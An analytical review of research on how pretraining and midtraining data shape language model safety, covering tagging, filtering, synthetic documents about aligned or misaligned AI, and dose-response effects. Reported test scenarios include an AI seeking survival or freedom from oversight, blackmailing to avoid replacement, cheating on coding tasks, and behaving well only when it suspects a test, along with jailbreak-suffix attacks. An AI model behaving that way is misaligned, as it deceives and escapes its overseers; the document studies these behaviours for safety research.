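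The team's figures don't support its claim that moral education produced the largest gain. Moral education lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting, 8.5 for refusals and about 12 for tags. These numbers also depend on the order in which the data was added, since later data can only fix what earlier data left unfixed.

The table can't be read as a dose-response curve, because each step from the third row to the fifth adds a new kind of text and also increases the total amount of text about harm and how to handle it. Moral education might help because it explains reasons, as the team suggests, or simply because it adds more text about harm. To tell which, the team would have had to train models on different amounts of one kind of text. The tagged model in the last row also got some tagged examples in post-training, which further complicates the comparison.

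Training on refusals could make a model refuse too often. The team tested this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. They report no loss of helpfulness in the results section, but they acknowledge in the paper's introduction that refusals increased modestly.

### How a tag works

If a label comes before a text, a language model learns how probable the text is given that label. Suppose every text in a corpus is either good or bad. The probability of a text x is then

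P(x) = P(good) · P(x | good) + P(bad) · P(x | bad)

Ordinary training teaches the model the left side, the mixture of both kinds. Training with labels teaches it the two conditional probabilities on the right. The developer can then use only the first by putting the "good" label before the text the model will continue.

If 3% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic, an ordinary model that imitates the corpus perfectly writes a toxic sentence 3% of the time. With perfect labels, a tagged model that starts from the "good" label never writes one. If the classifier misses a fifth of the toxic sentences, the missed ones make up about 0.6% of the sentences labeled "good", so the tagged model writes toxic sentences at that rate. Filtering the corpus with the same errors would give the same rate, but the tagged model still learns from the toxic text, including its facts and vocabulary.

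Researchers had used such labels to control style and topic since at least 2017. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied them to pretraining as a safety measure. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. Detoxify, an automatic rater, scored each sentence for toxicity, and the team put a special token for "good" or "bad" in front of all but a random 1% of sentences. They left those untagged because this slightly improved the model's general ability.

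When the team generated 4,096 samples from the "good" token, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model trained on the same text without tags. Tagging balanced low toxicity and general ability better than filtering or the three other methods they tried. The tagged model was still vulnerable to a determined attacker. When another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out offensive text, building on those that had worked best so far, the tagged model's toxicity kept rising over ten rounds, though it stayed far below the ordinary model's.

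Maini and colleagues use their tag in the opposite way, as something to avoid. They insert a special token at about 5% of positions in unsafe passages and never in safe text. As the model writes, the probability it assigns to this token coming next is therefore a running estimate of danger. Their method, Safe Beam Search, develops several candidate answers in parallel. At each step it discards the half most likely to produce the danger token next, then continues with the most likely of the remaining candidates.

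The team also tried inserting the token at 3% and 10% of positions, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. These tests varied how densely the token appears within unsafe passages, while the share of documents that carry it stayed the same.

### Tagging different shares of a corpus

In a study from Nvidia, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) varied the share of tagged text. They split a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4.1% of samples scored 0.5 or more, and 34.6% scored below 0.1. In the main version of their method, they tagged 90% of the samples in each group with a short introductory sentence, such as a statement that the following post is non-toxic. As a result, 3.7% of all samples were tagged as toxic and 31.1% as non-toxic, while the other 65% were unchanged.

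At inference, the developer puts the non-toxic sentence in front of the prompt. The team measured toxicity much as Longpre and colleagues did, by the share of *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts with at least one toxic continuation. On average across four models, tagging reduced this rate by 61%. Replacing all samples that scored 0.5 or more with non-toxic ones reduced it by 17%. In a larger, 8.3-billion-parameter model, the rate was 35% with ordinary training, 28% with filtering and 11% with tagging.

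Nearly all of this effect depends on using the tag. Without the introductory sentence in the prompt, the smallest tagged model gave a toxic continuation to 33% of prompts, compared with 36% for the ordinary model. The training therefore gives developers a way to control toxicity but hardly changes what the model does by default. The team acknowledges that anyone who can write the start of the prompt can use the toxic tag to get more toxic text.

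Prabhumoye and colleagues then reduced the share of samples with a non-toxic tag while keeping the toxic tags on 3.7%. The table shows how much each version lowered the toxicity rate relative to an ordinary model when the tag was in the prompt.

| Model size | Training samples | 3.8% tagged non-toxic | 17.3% | 31.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 96 million | 36.8% | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| 357 million | 150 million | 27.4% | 48.2% | 59.7% |
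| 1.3 billion | 96 million | 59.6% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 150 million | 51.4% | 58.4% | 63.5% |

In all four rows, the effect levels off as the share grows. The largest share (31.1%) is about eight times the smallest (3.8%), but the smallest produces between 46% and 95% of the largest share's effect. The larger model needs fewer tagged samples, perhaps because it learns what the tag means from fewer examples.

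The Hill function with h = 1 fits the first row well. A curve that starts at zero and passes through the first and last values has a half-effect share of 2.9% and levels off at a 65% reduction. At a share of 17.3%, it predicts a reduction of 55.5%, close to the measured 54.6%. The same calculation for the second row gives a half-effect share of 6.1% but misses the middle value by more than 4 points. The effect clearly flattens, but three doses are too few to determine where.

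The second and fourth rows also show that the number of tagged samples alone doesn't determine the effect. At a share of 3.8%, the longer training runs included 5.7 million samples with a non-toxic tag, compared with 3.6 million in the shorter ones. Yet the reduction was smaller in the longer runs for both model sizes. Either the share matters more than the number of tagged samples, or the results vary by several points from run to run.

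The same team also varied the strength of a filter that replaced the most toxic samples with non-toxic ones, keeping the amount of data constant. Replacing 4.1% of samples lowered the smallest model's toxicity rate from 36% to 29%. Replacing 8.1% lowered it to 25%, and a stricter cutoff, which replaced somewhere between 8 and 15%, lowered it to 23%. Returns diminished a little, but there was no sign of a threshold.

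This filter worked better than the mild ones that Longpre and colleagues applied to C4, where removing 5.1% of documents barely changed toxic output. One reason may be that it scored shorter pieces of text, which probably catches more of the toxic text because a long document can contain a very toxic page and still get a low score overall. When Prabhumoye's team removed whole documents that scored 0.5 or more, 2.5% of the total, toxicity fell by only 4.6%.

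### Starting earlier means a larger dose

Maini and colleagues compared tagging in pretraining with tagging only in post-training. After the math fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8% with tagging in pretraining and about 30% with tagging only in post-training. They concluded that late training cannot undo what a model has absorbed in pretraining. But post-training uses far less text, so the late version also involved far fewer tags.

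Korbak and colleagues ran a similar comparison, adding tags from the beginning of training, for the second half or for the last tenth. In their test for leaked personal information, such as names and email addresses, the scores were 0.0013, 0.0018 and 0.0023 respectively (lower is better). Starting earlier gave better scores, but the earliest version also had twice as many tagged tokens as the middle one and ten times as many as the latest. The two later versions were also at a disadvantage because introducing the two new tag tokens made the model worse for the next 100 million tokens of training, a third of the shortest tagged run.

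Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) focused on timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Their team overlaps with Maini's and used the same kinds of data. They trained their models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and then switching to a mixture that included rewritten pages, refusals and, in one version, tagged unsafe text.

| Point of the switch | Tokens of safe text only | Tokens of the new mixture | Average on seven general benchmarks |
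|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (from the start) | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1% |

The best switching point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, models that switched at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful requests, before and after post-training. The base model trained only on safe text complied most, which matches the same group's earlier result. After fine-tuning on math problems, switching at 20% was best. With Safe Beam Search, which uses the tags, switching at 0% was best at all three stages.

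The results changed again when the team attacked the models with a program that searches for a string of characters which, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Models that used Safe Beam Search were more robust if they had switched at 20 or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

These models differ in dose as well as timing. Let T be the total number of training tokens, f the fraction of training that has passed at the switch, and s the share of safety text in the new mixture. The model's exposure to safety text is then

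E = s × (1 − f) × T

If s were 10%, the four models would train on 60, 48, 24 and 0 billion tokens of safety text. Whatever the value of s, the model that switches at 60% trains on two-fifths as much safety text as the one that starts at 0%.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing itself must matter because more safety text did not consistently make models safer. Their results rule out the idea that more is always better, but not a U-shaped response to dose, in which a moderate amount of safety text works best whenever it arrives. Li and colleagues found a U-shaped curve for 4chan text by changing its amount, without studying timing. The Safe Beam Search results are even easier to explain by dose, since the model with the most tagged text was the safest outside the attack test.

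An experimenter could separate the effect of timing from that of total exposure by holding exposure constant. A mixture with 10% safety text from the start and one with 25% from the 60% mark both give 60 billion tokens of safety text, but the second is more concentrated, so concentration would vary along with timing. The experimenter could instead keep the concentration the same and move a block of fixed length to different points in training, but the model would have more time to forget an earlier block. No single design isolates timing completely, but agreement between these two would be much stronger evidence than a change of starting point alone.

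### Scores for values

All of these experiments used scores for toxicity, safety or personal information. There seems to be no published experiment that selected or tagged web text by a score for values or ethics at three or more shares of the training data, although one would be easy to miss in such a fast-growing literature. The closest substitutes are Prabhumoye and colleagues' tagging and filtering series, both based on toxicity.

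*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a more similar kind of score. It describes a prompt for having a language model rate web documents for harmful, coercive or otherwise misaligned content. The paper uses these ratings to build fine-tuning sets, not to change the share of such documents in pretraining. In the fine-tuning sets, each document serves as the answer to a question written to fit it.

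The value-scored corpus outlined in *Do LLMs Have Values?* would be a more direct test, but it appears to be only a proposal. The paper's results cover prompts, step-by-step reasoning and two kinds of fine-tuning, with further pretraining on a selected corpus as the last resort if these fail. Of the paper's 20 combinations of model and value, only tradition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, reached that stage. It did so only because none of the other methods moved the model's score far enough. The paper counts this case as a successful prediction because the other methods it tried on a second dataset also failed. These failures show that the value is hard to shift by those methods, but not how much selected text would shift it.

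The toxicity results may not apply to values. Toxicity scores depend heavily on swearwords and slurs, so a small model can probably learn to link a tag to those words from relatively few examples. A document's attitude to obedience or tradition depends more on its argument than on its vocabulary, so a tag for that attitude might need a larger share of documents, or a larger model, to have much effect.

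## Documents about AI: removing nine percent and adding one

Web text contains a lot about AI, from novels in which computers turn on their makers to research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. A model trained on this text and prompted to act as an AI assistant may behave like the AI systems in those novels and papers. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested the idea by changing only the text about AI in a training corpus. They removed text about AI using a list of keywords, rather than by scoring documents for values, and added synthetic documents in which an AI system behaves well or badly.

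### A blocklist for text about AI

Some terms on the blocklist were enough on their own to remove a document, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", the name of the network design behind most language models. Other terms led to removal only in combination, when a document contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from lists that included "kills", "dangerous" and "goals".

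The team wanted to flag all 230 hand-labeled documents about misaligned AI or conflict between humans and other intelligent beings, but less than 10% of the corpus overall. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. To keep the corpus at its original size, the team replaced the flagged documents with copies of randomly chosen remaining documents, so the filtered model was trained on each remaining pretraining document about 1.1 times on average.

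The 9.3% figure is a poor measure of how much of the corpus was about misaligned AI. A page about a school robotics club and its goals would match the list. The team's examples of flagged documents include a news story about military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course. The share of text that shows AI behaving badly is probably much smaller, but nobody measured it.

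### Fifteen million synthetic documents

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from texts on AI safety. It drew 2,671 questions from articles, essays and podcast transcripts, and 1,503 from a textbook. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current system's goals. The team wanted the misaligned option to tempt a system with almost any goal, so that option usually offers survival, resources or freedom from oversight.

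For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The models used formats such as research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. In total, they wrote about 15 million documents containing 11 billion tokens. They wrote none for the textbook questions, so those questions show whether an effect carries over to other situations.

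Two models were trained on the unfiltered corpus, one with the aligned documents added and the other with the misaligned ones. Each got 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1% of each stage. Another model was trained on the filtered corpus with the aligned documents added. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
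|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Unfiltered + misaligned documents | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Unfiltered + aligned documents | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered + aligned documents | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Adding aligned documents equal to 1% of the corpus lowered the misalignment rate far more than removing 9.3% of the corpus did, perhaps because the filtered model had seen hardly any examples of an AI system in a difficult situation. Adding misaligned documents had a small effect on the questions they matched and almost none on the others. The limits of the scale don't explain why the aligned documents had a larger effect, since the unfiltered model's misalignment rate was 45% and so had more room to rise than to fall.

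Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on its own, but by only 5 when aligned documents were also added. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering adds too little to justify the effort. However, it removed about the same proportion of misaligned choices in both cases. If filtering and adding aligned documents had each removed the same fraction in combination as they did alone, the combined model's rate would have been 6.4% on the matched questions and 3.2% on the others. The measured rates were 4.2% and 4.0%.

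### What two-option questions can show

The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option gets a misalignment rate of exactly 50%. Rates of 45% and 51% are close to that, which makes them weak evidence that a model leans either way.

Position also complicates the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models. If a fraction b of a model's answers depends only on position, and the model picks the misaligned action at rate m in the rest, its measured rate is

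b/2 + (1 − b)m

If two models both have m = 30%, but one never answers by position and the other does so half the time, their measured rates are 30% and 40% respectively. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias in the study, so part of its 14-point gap to the filtered model could come from that bias. Position bias can't explain the 9% rate of the model with aligned documents, because a rate that low requires the model to respond to the content of the options.

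The questions make it clear which option is misaligned. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore measures which kind of AI a small model expects itself to be, not whether it would deceive anyone during a real task.

The team tested only one nonzero share of each kind of document, so the effect could grow in proportion to the share or level off at a tenth of it. The team also trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. The paper's standard errors, mostly 1 or 2 points, reflect differences between wordings of the questions, not how much the rates would vary if the training were repeated.

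The textbook questions are a limited check on whether the effect generalizes, because they have the same author, format and broad subject as the article questions. A personality test differs more from the article questions. On that test, the base model trained with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model, but the documents hardly affected the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Post-training then removed most of the effect on Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

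The effect also depends heavily on what the documents contain. In another experiment, the team had public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI character, so that Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gained a steadfast AI companion. The rewritten novels came to 881 million tokens, more than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents that the team used in midtraining, but they lowered the misalignment rate much less. The team suggests this is because the scenario documents closely resembled the test questions and because most of a novel is plot and scenery. The novels probably contained far fewer descriptions of how an AI should act under pressure.

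### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training. The next table gives their rates on the questions with matching documents. In the last column, the prompt also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Base model | After post-training | With the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
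| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered + misaligned documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered + aligned documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Filtered + aligned documents | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% |

About three-fifths of the aligned documents' effect remained, with the gap to the unfiltered model shrinking from 36 points to 22. The filter's effect shrank from 14 points to 4, although it was 10 points when the prompt was only "You are an AI assistant." When the aligned documents were included, filtering no longer made a consistent difference.

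Post-training made the models with aligned documents slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a difference in subject between the post-training data, which taught models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, and the questions, which are about deception and power-seeking. Because post-training neither reinforced nor directly opposed what the documents taught, this is a mild test of whether the documents' effect persists. The experiment also leaves open how much the documents would add to better post-training. OLMo-3 7B, an open model of about the same size, had a misalignment rate of 15.2% with fuller post-training and none of these documents.

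The model trained with misaligned documents ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. The team mentions a possible explanation from the 4chan experiment, in which toxic text made a model easier to correct later. But the result could also be an accident of one training run. The model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the share of misaligned documents stayed at 1%, and the team could not explain why.

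The effects lasted through a further 728 million tokens of training on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code, with the models keeping roughly the rates they had after post-training. But when the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. No kind of pretraining consistently protected against this.

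Training on the aligned documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks of general ability from 49% to 45%, with most of the loss in two tests of science and everyday reasoning.

### The same documents late in training

The team also tried adding the documents late. One version received 500 million tokens of them, only in midtraining. For another, the team trained a finished base model on the same 500 million synthetic tokens plus 500 million tokens repeated from midtraining. The rates below are again for questions with matching documents.

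| When the aligned documents came | Synthetic tokens | Share of that stage | Share of all training before post-training | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 0.09% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Last billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 50% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Models that got half a billion tokens at the very end did nearly as well, after post-training, as models that got eleven times as many spread throughout. The 2-point difference is too small to trust. With the "helpful, honest, harmless" prompt, the rates were 9.4% and 9.3%, and on the filtered corpus the late version did better (11.9% against 15.6%). Late insertion also reduced general ability less, with an average benchmark score of 47%. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit with an existing base model, without new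 pretraining.

This result counts against using share to measure dose. The two late versions had the same documents, the same count and the same share of total training, yet their rates after post-training were 24.2% and 15.2%. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, followed the same schedule in both, so it probably isn't the reason. The versions differed in how concentrated the documents were and how much other text came after them.

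A simple model of forgetting shows how much this could matter. Suppose the influence of a synthetic token halves with every H tokens of later training. If synthetic documents make up a share s of the last L tokens, the effective dose at the end is

D = s × (H / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−L/H))

With a made-up half-life of 10 billion tokens, D is 144 million tokens for documents spread throughout training, 140 million for midtraining only and 483 million for the last billion tokens. The first two values are close because nearly everything before midtraining has faded. This roughly fits the base models, whose rates are similar for the first two versions and far lower for the last.

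Forgetting would shrink all three doses by the same factor, so it can't explain why the midtraining version fell so far behind the one with documents throughout after post-training. Perhaps long exposure makes an effect harder to displace. The midtraining version also had the highest rate of the three on the filtered corpus (20.4%), which makes chance a less likely explanation. Sam and colleagues varied when safety text entered pretraining and found one sign of such a lasting effect. The earlier the text began, the more easily a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity, though an earlier start again meant a larger dose.

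Timing mattered even more for the misaligned documents. Spread throughout training, they raised the base model's rate by 6 points. A tenth as many documents raised it by 22 points when added in midtraining and by 29 when added in the last billion tokens. In both of these cases, about 10 points of the increase remained after post-training. The small effect in the main experiment therefore understates how much such documents can change a model's behavior.

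Even 500 million tokens may be more than necessary. The team tested models after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, and most approached their final rate early. At a share of 1%, each interval contains about 84 million synthetic tokens. But midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions, so some of the early change may come from learning the format.

### A larger model and less familiar tests

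The post-training in these experiments left out the long reinforcement learning that current reasoning models go through. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test that included it. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice's team, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones, with no other text mixed in. A third copy skipped this step. The researchers then trained all three on example answers and with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. They left out safety training, which might have hidden or amplified the effect.

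On the original two-option questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned ones did worst, as expected. The gaps between the copies were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The order did not hold in chat. OpenAI used seven tests, including one for deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations and one in which the model could blackmail a person to avoid being replaced. The copies trained with aligned documents scored about the same as those trained with misaligned documents on five of the tests. The aligned copies did better on the blackmail test but worse on a test of concern for human well-being.

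Both copies scored at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained without the documents. If the documents' message were responsible for these scores, the misaligned documents should have lowered them. The researchers suggest that the documents simply made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. They also raise the possibility that such documents make a model better at recognizing tests, so that it behaves well only when it suspects one.

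In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. These tests included covert rule-breaking and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. On most of the chat tests, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents had.

This suggests that the large effects in the original study depended on how closely the questions resembled the documents. It does not contradict that study, which tested only multiple-choice answers. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may need to come earlier in training. That amount is a little smaller than the half billion tokens that worked late in training for Tice's team, but it may have been much smaller relative to everything else the larger model had learned.

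### When later examples point the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues varied the number of midtraining tokens and the training that followed. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to ship crews. In one set of synthetic documents, dispatchers follow a charter that favors qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year, while in another they choose the cheapest crew. The team mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, then briefly trained the model as an assistant.

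The team next gave the model 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the price favored the same crew, so the examples did not reveal which rule the dispatcher was following. They then tested the model on cases where the two rules conflicted. The table shows how often Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chose the charter's crew. For the control models, ordinary text replaced the documents.

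| Midtraining tokens | Control | Charter documents | Charter documents, then 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21% | 18% | 7% |
| 5 million | 29% | 39% | 7% |
| 19 million | 18% | 49% | 9% |
| 50 million | 22% | 65% | 9% |

With ambiguous examples, the documents had no visible effect at 1 million tokens. At the larger doses they raised the rate by 10, 31 and 43 percentage points over the control. The gain per million tokens fell from about 2 points at the 5-million dose to 0.9 at 50 million, so the curve was starting to flatten. The lack of an effect at 1 million could indicate a threshold, but it could also be noise, since the controls ranged from 18% to 29% and each figure comes from a single training run.

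Model size mattered too. Training on up to 50 million tokens had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, while GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on 190 million.

For the last column, the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with examples in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew over the charter's. This erased the benefit of the charter documents at every dose. Models trained on those documents chose the charter's crew about as often as controls trained on the same conflicting examples, which chose it 6 to 9% of the time. In GLM-4.5-Air, the rate of choosing the charter's crew fell from 90% to 13%. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect, with 2% of examples in favor of the charter lowering the choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46% after training on documents about cheap crews.

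In conversation, GLM-4.5-Air described and endorsed the charter about as often after training on the conflicting examples as it had before. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect even without conflicting examples. In another Gemma model, training on ambiguous example answers left the charter version 34 points above the control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning, its lead was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

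The documents' content again made a large difference. About half of the charter documents contained worked examples of the dispatcher's decisions. When the team trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens without such examples, the model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time instead of 65%. This supports the suspicion that the documents from Tice's team worked so well partly because they showed AI systems making the same choices as in the test.

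The setting may exaggerate how fragile such effects are, because nothing in ordinary text supports an invented shipping charter, while honesty and kindness appear in millions of documents. But real post-training data probably contains more than a few examples that conflict with any given principle.

### Compassion and helpfulness

Two studies from one research group looked at compassion for animals, a value that rarely appears in ordinary post-training data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fewer than 3,000 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, it scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for a copy trained on questions and answers about the same subject. After further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, the two models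 scored 52.2% and 51.7%, respectively.

The advantage disappeared, but only part of the change looks like forgetting. The copy trained on questions and answers gained 11 points from examples that had nothing to do with animals, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions in general. The training sets also differed in size, with about 5.1 million tokens in the documents and 0.19 million in the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents after post-training, unlike Tice's team, and suggest that this order might explain why their effect faded faster.

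*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tests whether the subject of the later training matters. A Llama base model trained on 3,000 compassion documents scored 60.2% on the English questions of an updated version of the test. It scored 35.7% after 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and 65.2% after 5,000 programming examples, the latter not significantly different from its starting score. Reinforcement learning with only 1,500 prompts produced lower scores, 15.4% with helpfulness data and 30.3% with programming data.

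The paper's explanation is that helpfulness training uses the same parts of the model as moral judgment and so overwrites them, while programming mostly uses others. The experiment can't establish this because it had no model that went through the same later training without the compassion documents. A lower score might mean that compassion faded or that the answers got worse in general. There is some evidence that the answers got worse. After helpfulness training, the score on control questions about things that clearly cannot suffer fell from 56% to 22%, and the helpfulness data is known for errors and careless answers. The English part of the test also has only 30 questions, and a single language model graded all the answers.

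### Differences between base models

Overriding what a model learned earlier may take a lot of preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers usually build them by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one over the other.

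The team used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the base models' word probabilities, before any post-training.

To test how much preference data it would take to remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma on identical sets of 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs. The gap narrowed with more data and had largely closed by roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve some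 of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

These figures give the amount of later training, but nobody measured how much value-selected text lay behind the original difference. Llama and Gemma differ in their training data, design and much else, so the study doesn't show that any particular share of documents caused the gap. The figure of 100,000 pairs also doesn't apply to other values or methods. Tice's team used about 270,000 pairs in post-training, few of them relevant to deception or power-seeking, and a gap of 22 points remained. Baines's team needed only 164 examples to reverse a preference, because each example showed the model making the opposite choice in the task the team later tested.

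## Descriptions of AI users at shares from 0.1 to 100 percent

The synthetic documents in the previous section described AI systems and how they behave. Kumar and colleagues varied how documents describe the people who use AI, and trained models on five shares of such documents, from 0 to 100%. These documents are also synthetic text with a known message, rather than web text selected by a value score. They measured the models' stated beliefs about users and the money the models risked on another player, so the experiment gives two dose-response curves for the same training.

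### Four versions of each document

Each document starts from a user's role and a task, such as a brand strategist who asks an AI assistant to analyze how competitors position themselves. The team drew up 1,625 of these scenarios from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. For each document, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote an outline with a blank for the user's motive. It then wrote four versions, in which the user wants to help others, to pursue legitimate goals of their own, to get the task done, or to gain an advantage through deception or coercion. In the "prosocial" version, the strategist looks for market gaps to help a struggling cooperative of artisans. In the "antisocial" version, the strategist looks for psychological weaknesses that could be used to manipulate a competitor's clients into breaking their contracts. Every version presents its motive as the one research has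 found most common among AI users.

The four versions share a genre, names, a place, a date and an approximate length, so differences between the resulting models should come from the motive. The team assigned the names in advance because one invented person had appeared in more than half of all documents in a pilot run.

Each corpus had 12,358 documents, totaling about 11 million words. For each corpus, the team trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to predict the text, using a different random seed for each copy. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Each copy processed about 42.6 million tokens, roughly three passes through its corpus.

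Kumar and colleagues measured stated belief with 30 questions about why people use AI, ten in each of three formats. The original model chose the antisocial description 6.7% of the time, and the copies trained on antisocial documents chose it 97.8% of the time. Those copies read bad intent into 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a simulated fishery, five agents share a lake that they can fish indefinitely if each takes no more than a tenth of the stock per month. In all 15 runs where one of the five was an antisocial copy, the fishery lasted less than 12 months.

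These results come from models trained only on antisocial documents. At lower shares of these documents, the team tested stated beliefs and the trust game, but not the fishery or how models interpreted users' intent.

### The trust game

In the trust game described earlier, the model decides how much of its $10 to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and can return some of it. A purely selfish player would return nothing, so a sender who expects selfishness should keep the $10. People rarely keep it all. They typically send about half, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). Kumar and colleagues adapted their version from *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), which, as is usual in economics, measures trust by the amount sent.

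The prompt describes a hypothetical second player, sometimes with a record of past exchanges, and the model makes a single decision. In a separate prompt, the team asks how much the model would expect back if it sent the full $10.

After ten exchanges in which a person had returned little, the antisocial copies sent that person $0.08 on average, but they sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back. The original model sent similar amounts in both cases ($3.93 and $3.64). The training therefore seems to have lowered the model's trust in people, not its tolerance for risk in general. The contrast is weaker in OLMo, a second open model on which the team repeated the work. Its antisocial copies sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device, and its prosocial copies sent the device even more.

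### Five shares of a fixed budget

For the dose experiment, the team replaced part of a stream of 19,690 ordinary web documents with evenly spaced antisocial documents. They kept the total at about 14.1 million tokens and again trained for roughly three passes. For each seed, the larger doses include all the antisocial documents in the smaller ones, so the doses don't differ because of separate random draws.

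| Share of tokens | Distinct antisocial documents | Exposure, repeats included |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 14–15 | 42–45 |
| 1% | 130–131 | 392–395 |
| 10% | 1,286–1,305 | 3,880–3,937 |
| 100% | 12,358 | 38,871 |

Kumar and colleagues repeated the whole series with a different antisocial corpus because the first often describes the AI assistant too, for instance as a weapon for office politics. A model trained on it might have learned that assistants are tools for exploitation and acted accordingly. For the second corpus, the team told the writing model to describe only people and their purposes, and rejected documents that matched a list of phrases about the assistant's role. Some descriptions of the assistant still got through, including one that describes the AI system as "optimized for a world where the most common goal is to manipulate". The team also trained copies on the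 misaligned-AI documents from Tice's team, and these copies endorsed the antisocial description of users only 7.8% of the time.

The next table shows how often the copies endorsed the antisocial description and how much they sent to an unfamiliar person with no record. The paper shows the remaining results in a graph.

| Share of tokens | Endorsement, first corpus | Endorsement, second corpus | Money sent, first corpus | Money sent, second corpus |
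|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | – | – |
| 1% | 64.4% | 64.4% | $4.38 | $5.41 |
| 100% | 97.8% | 100% | $3.51 | $4.88 |

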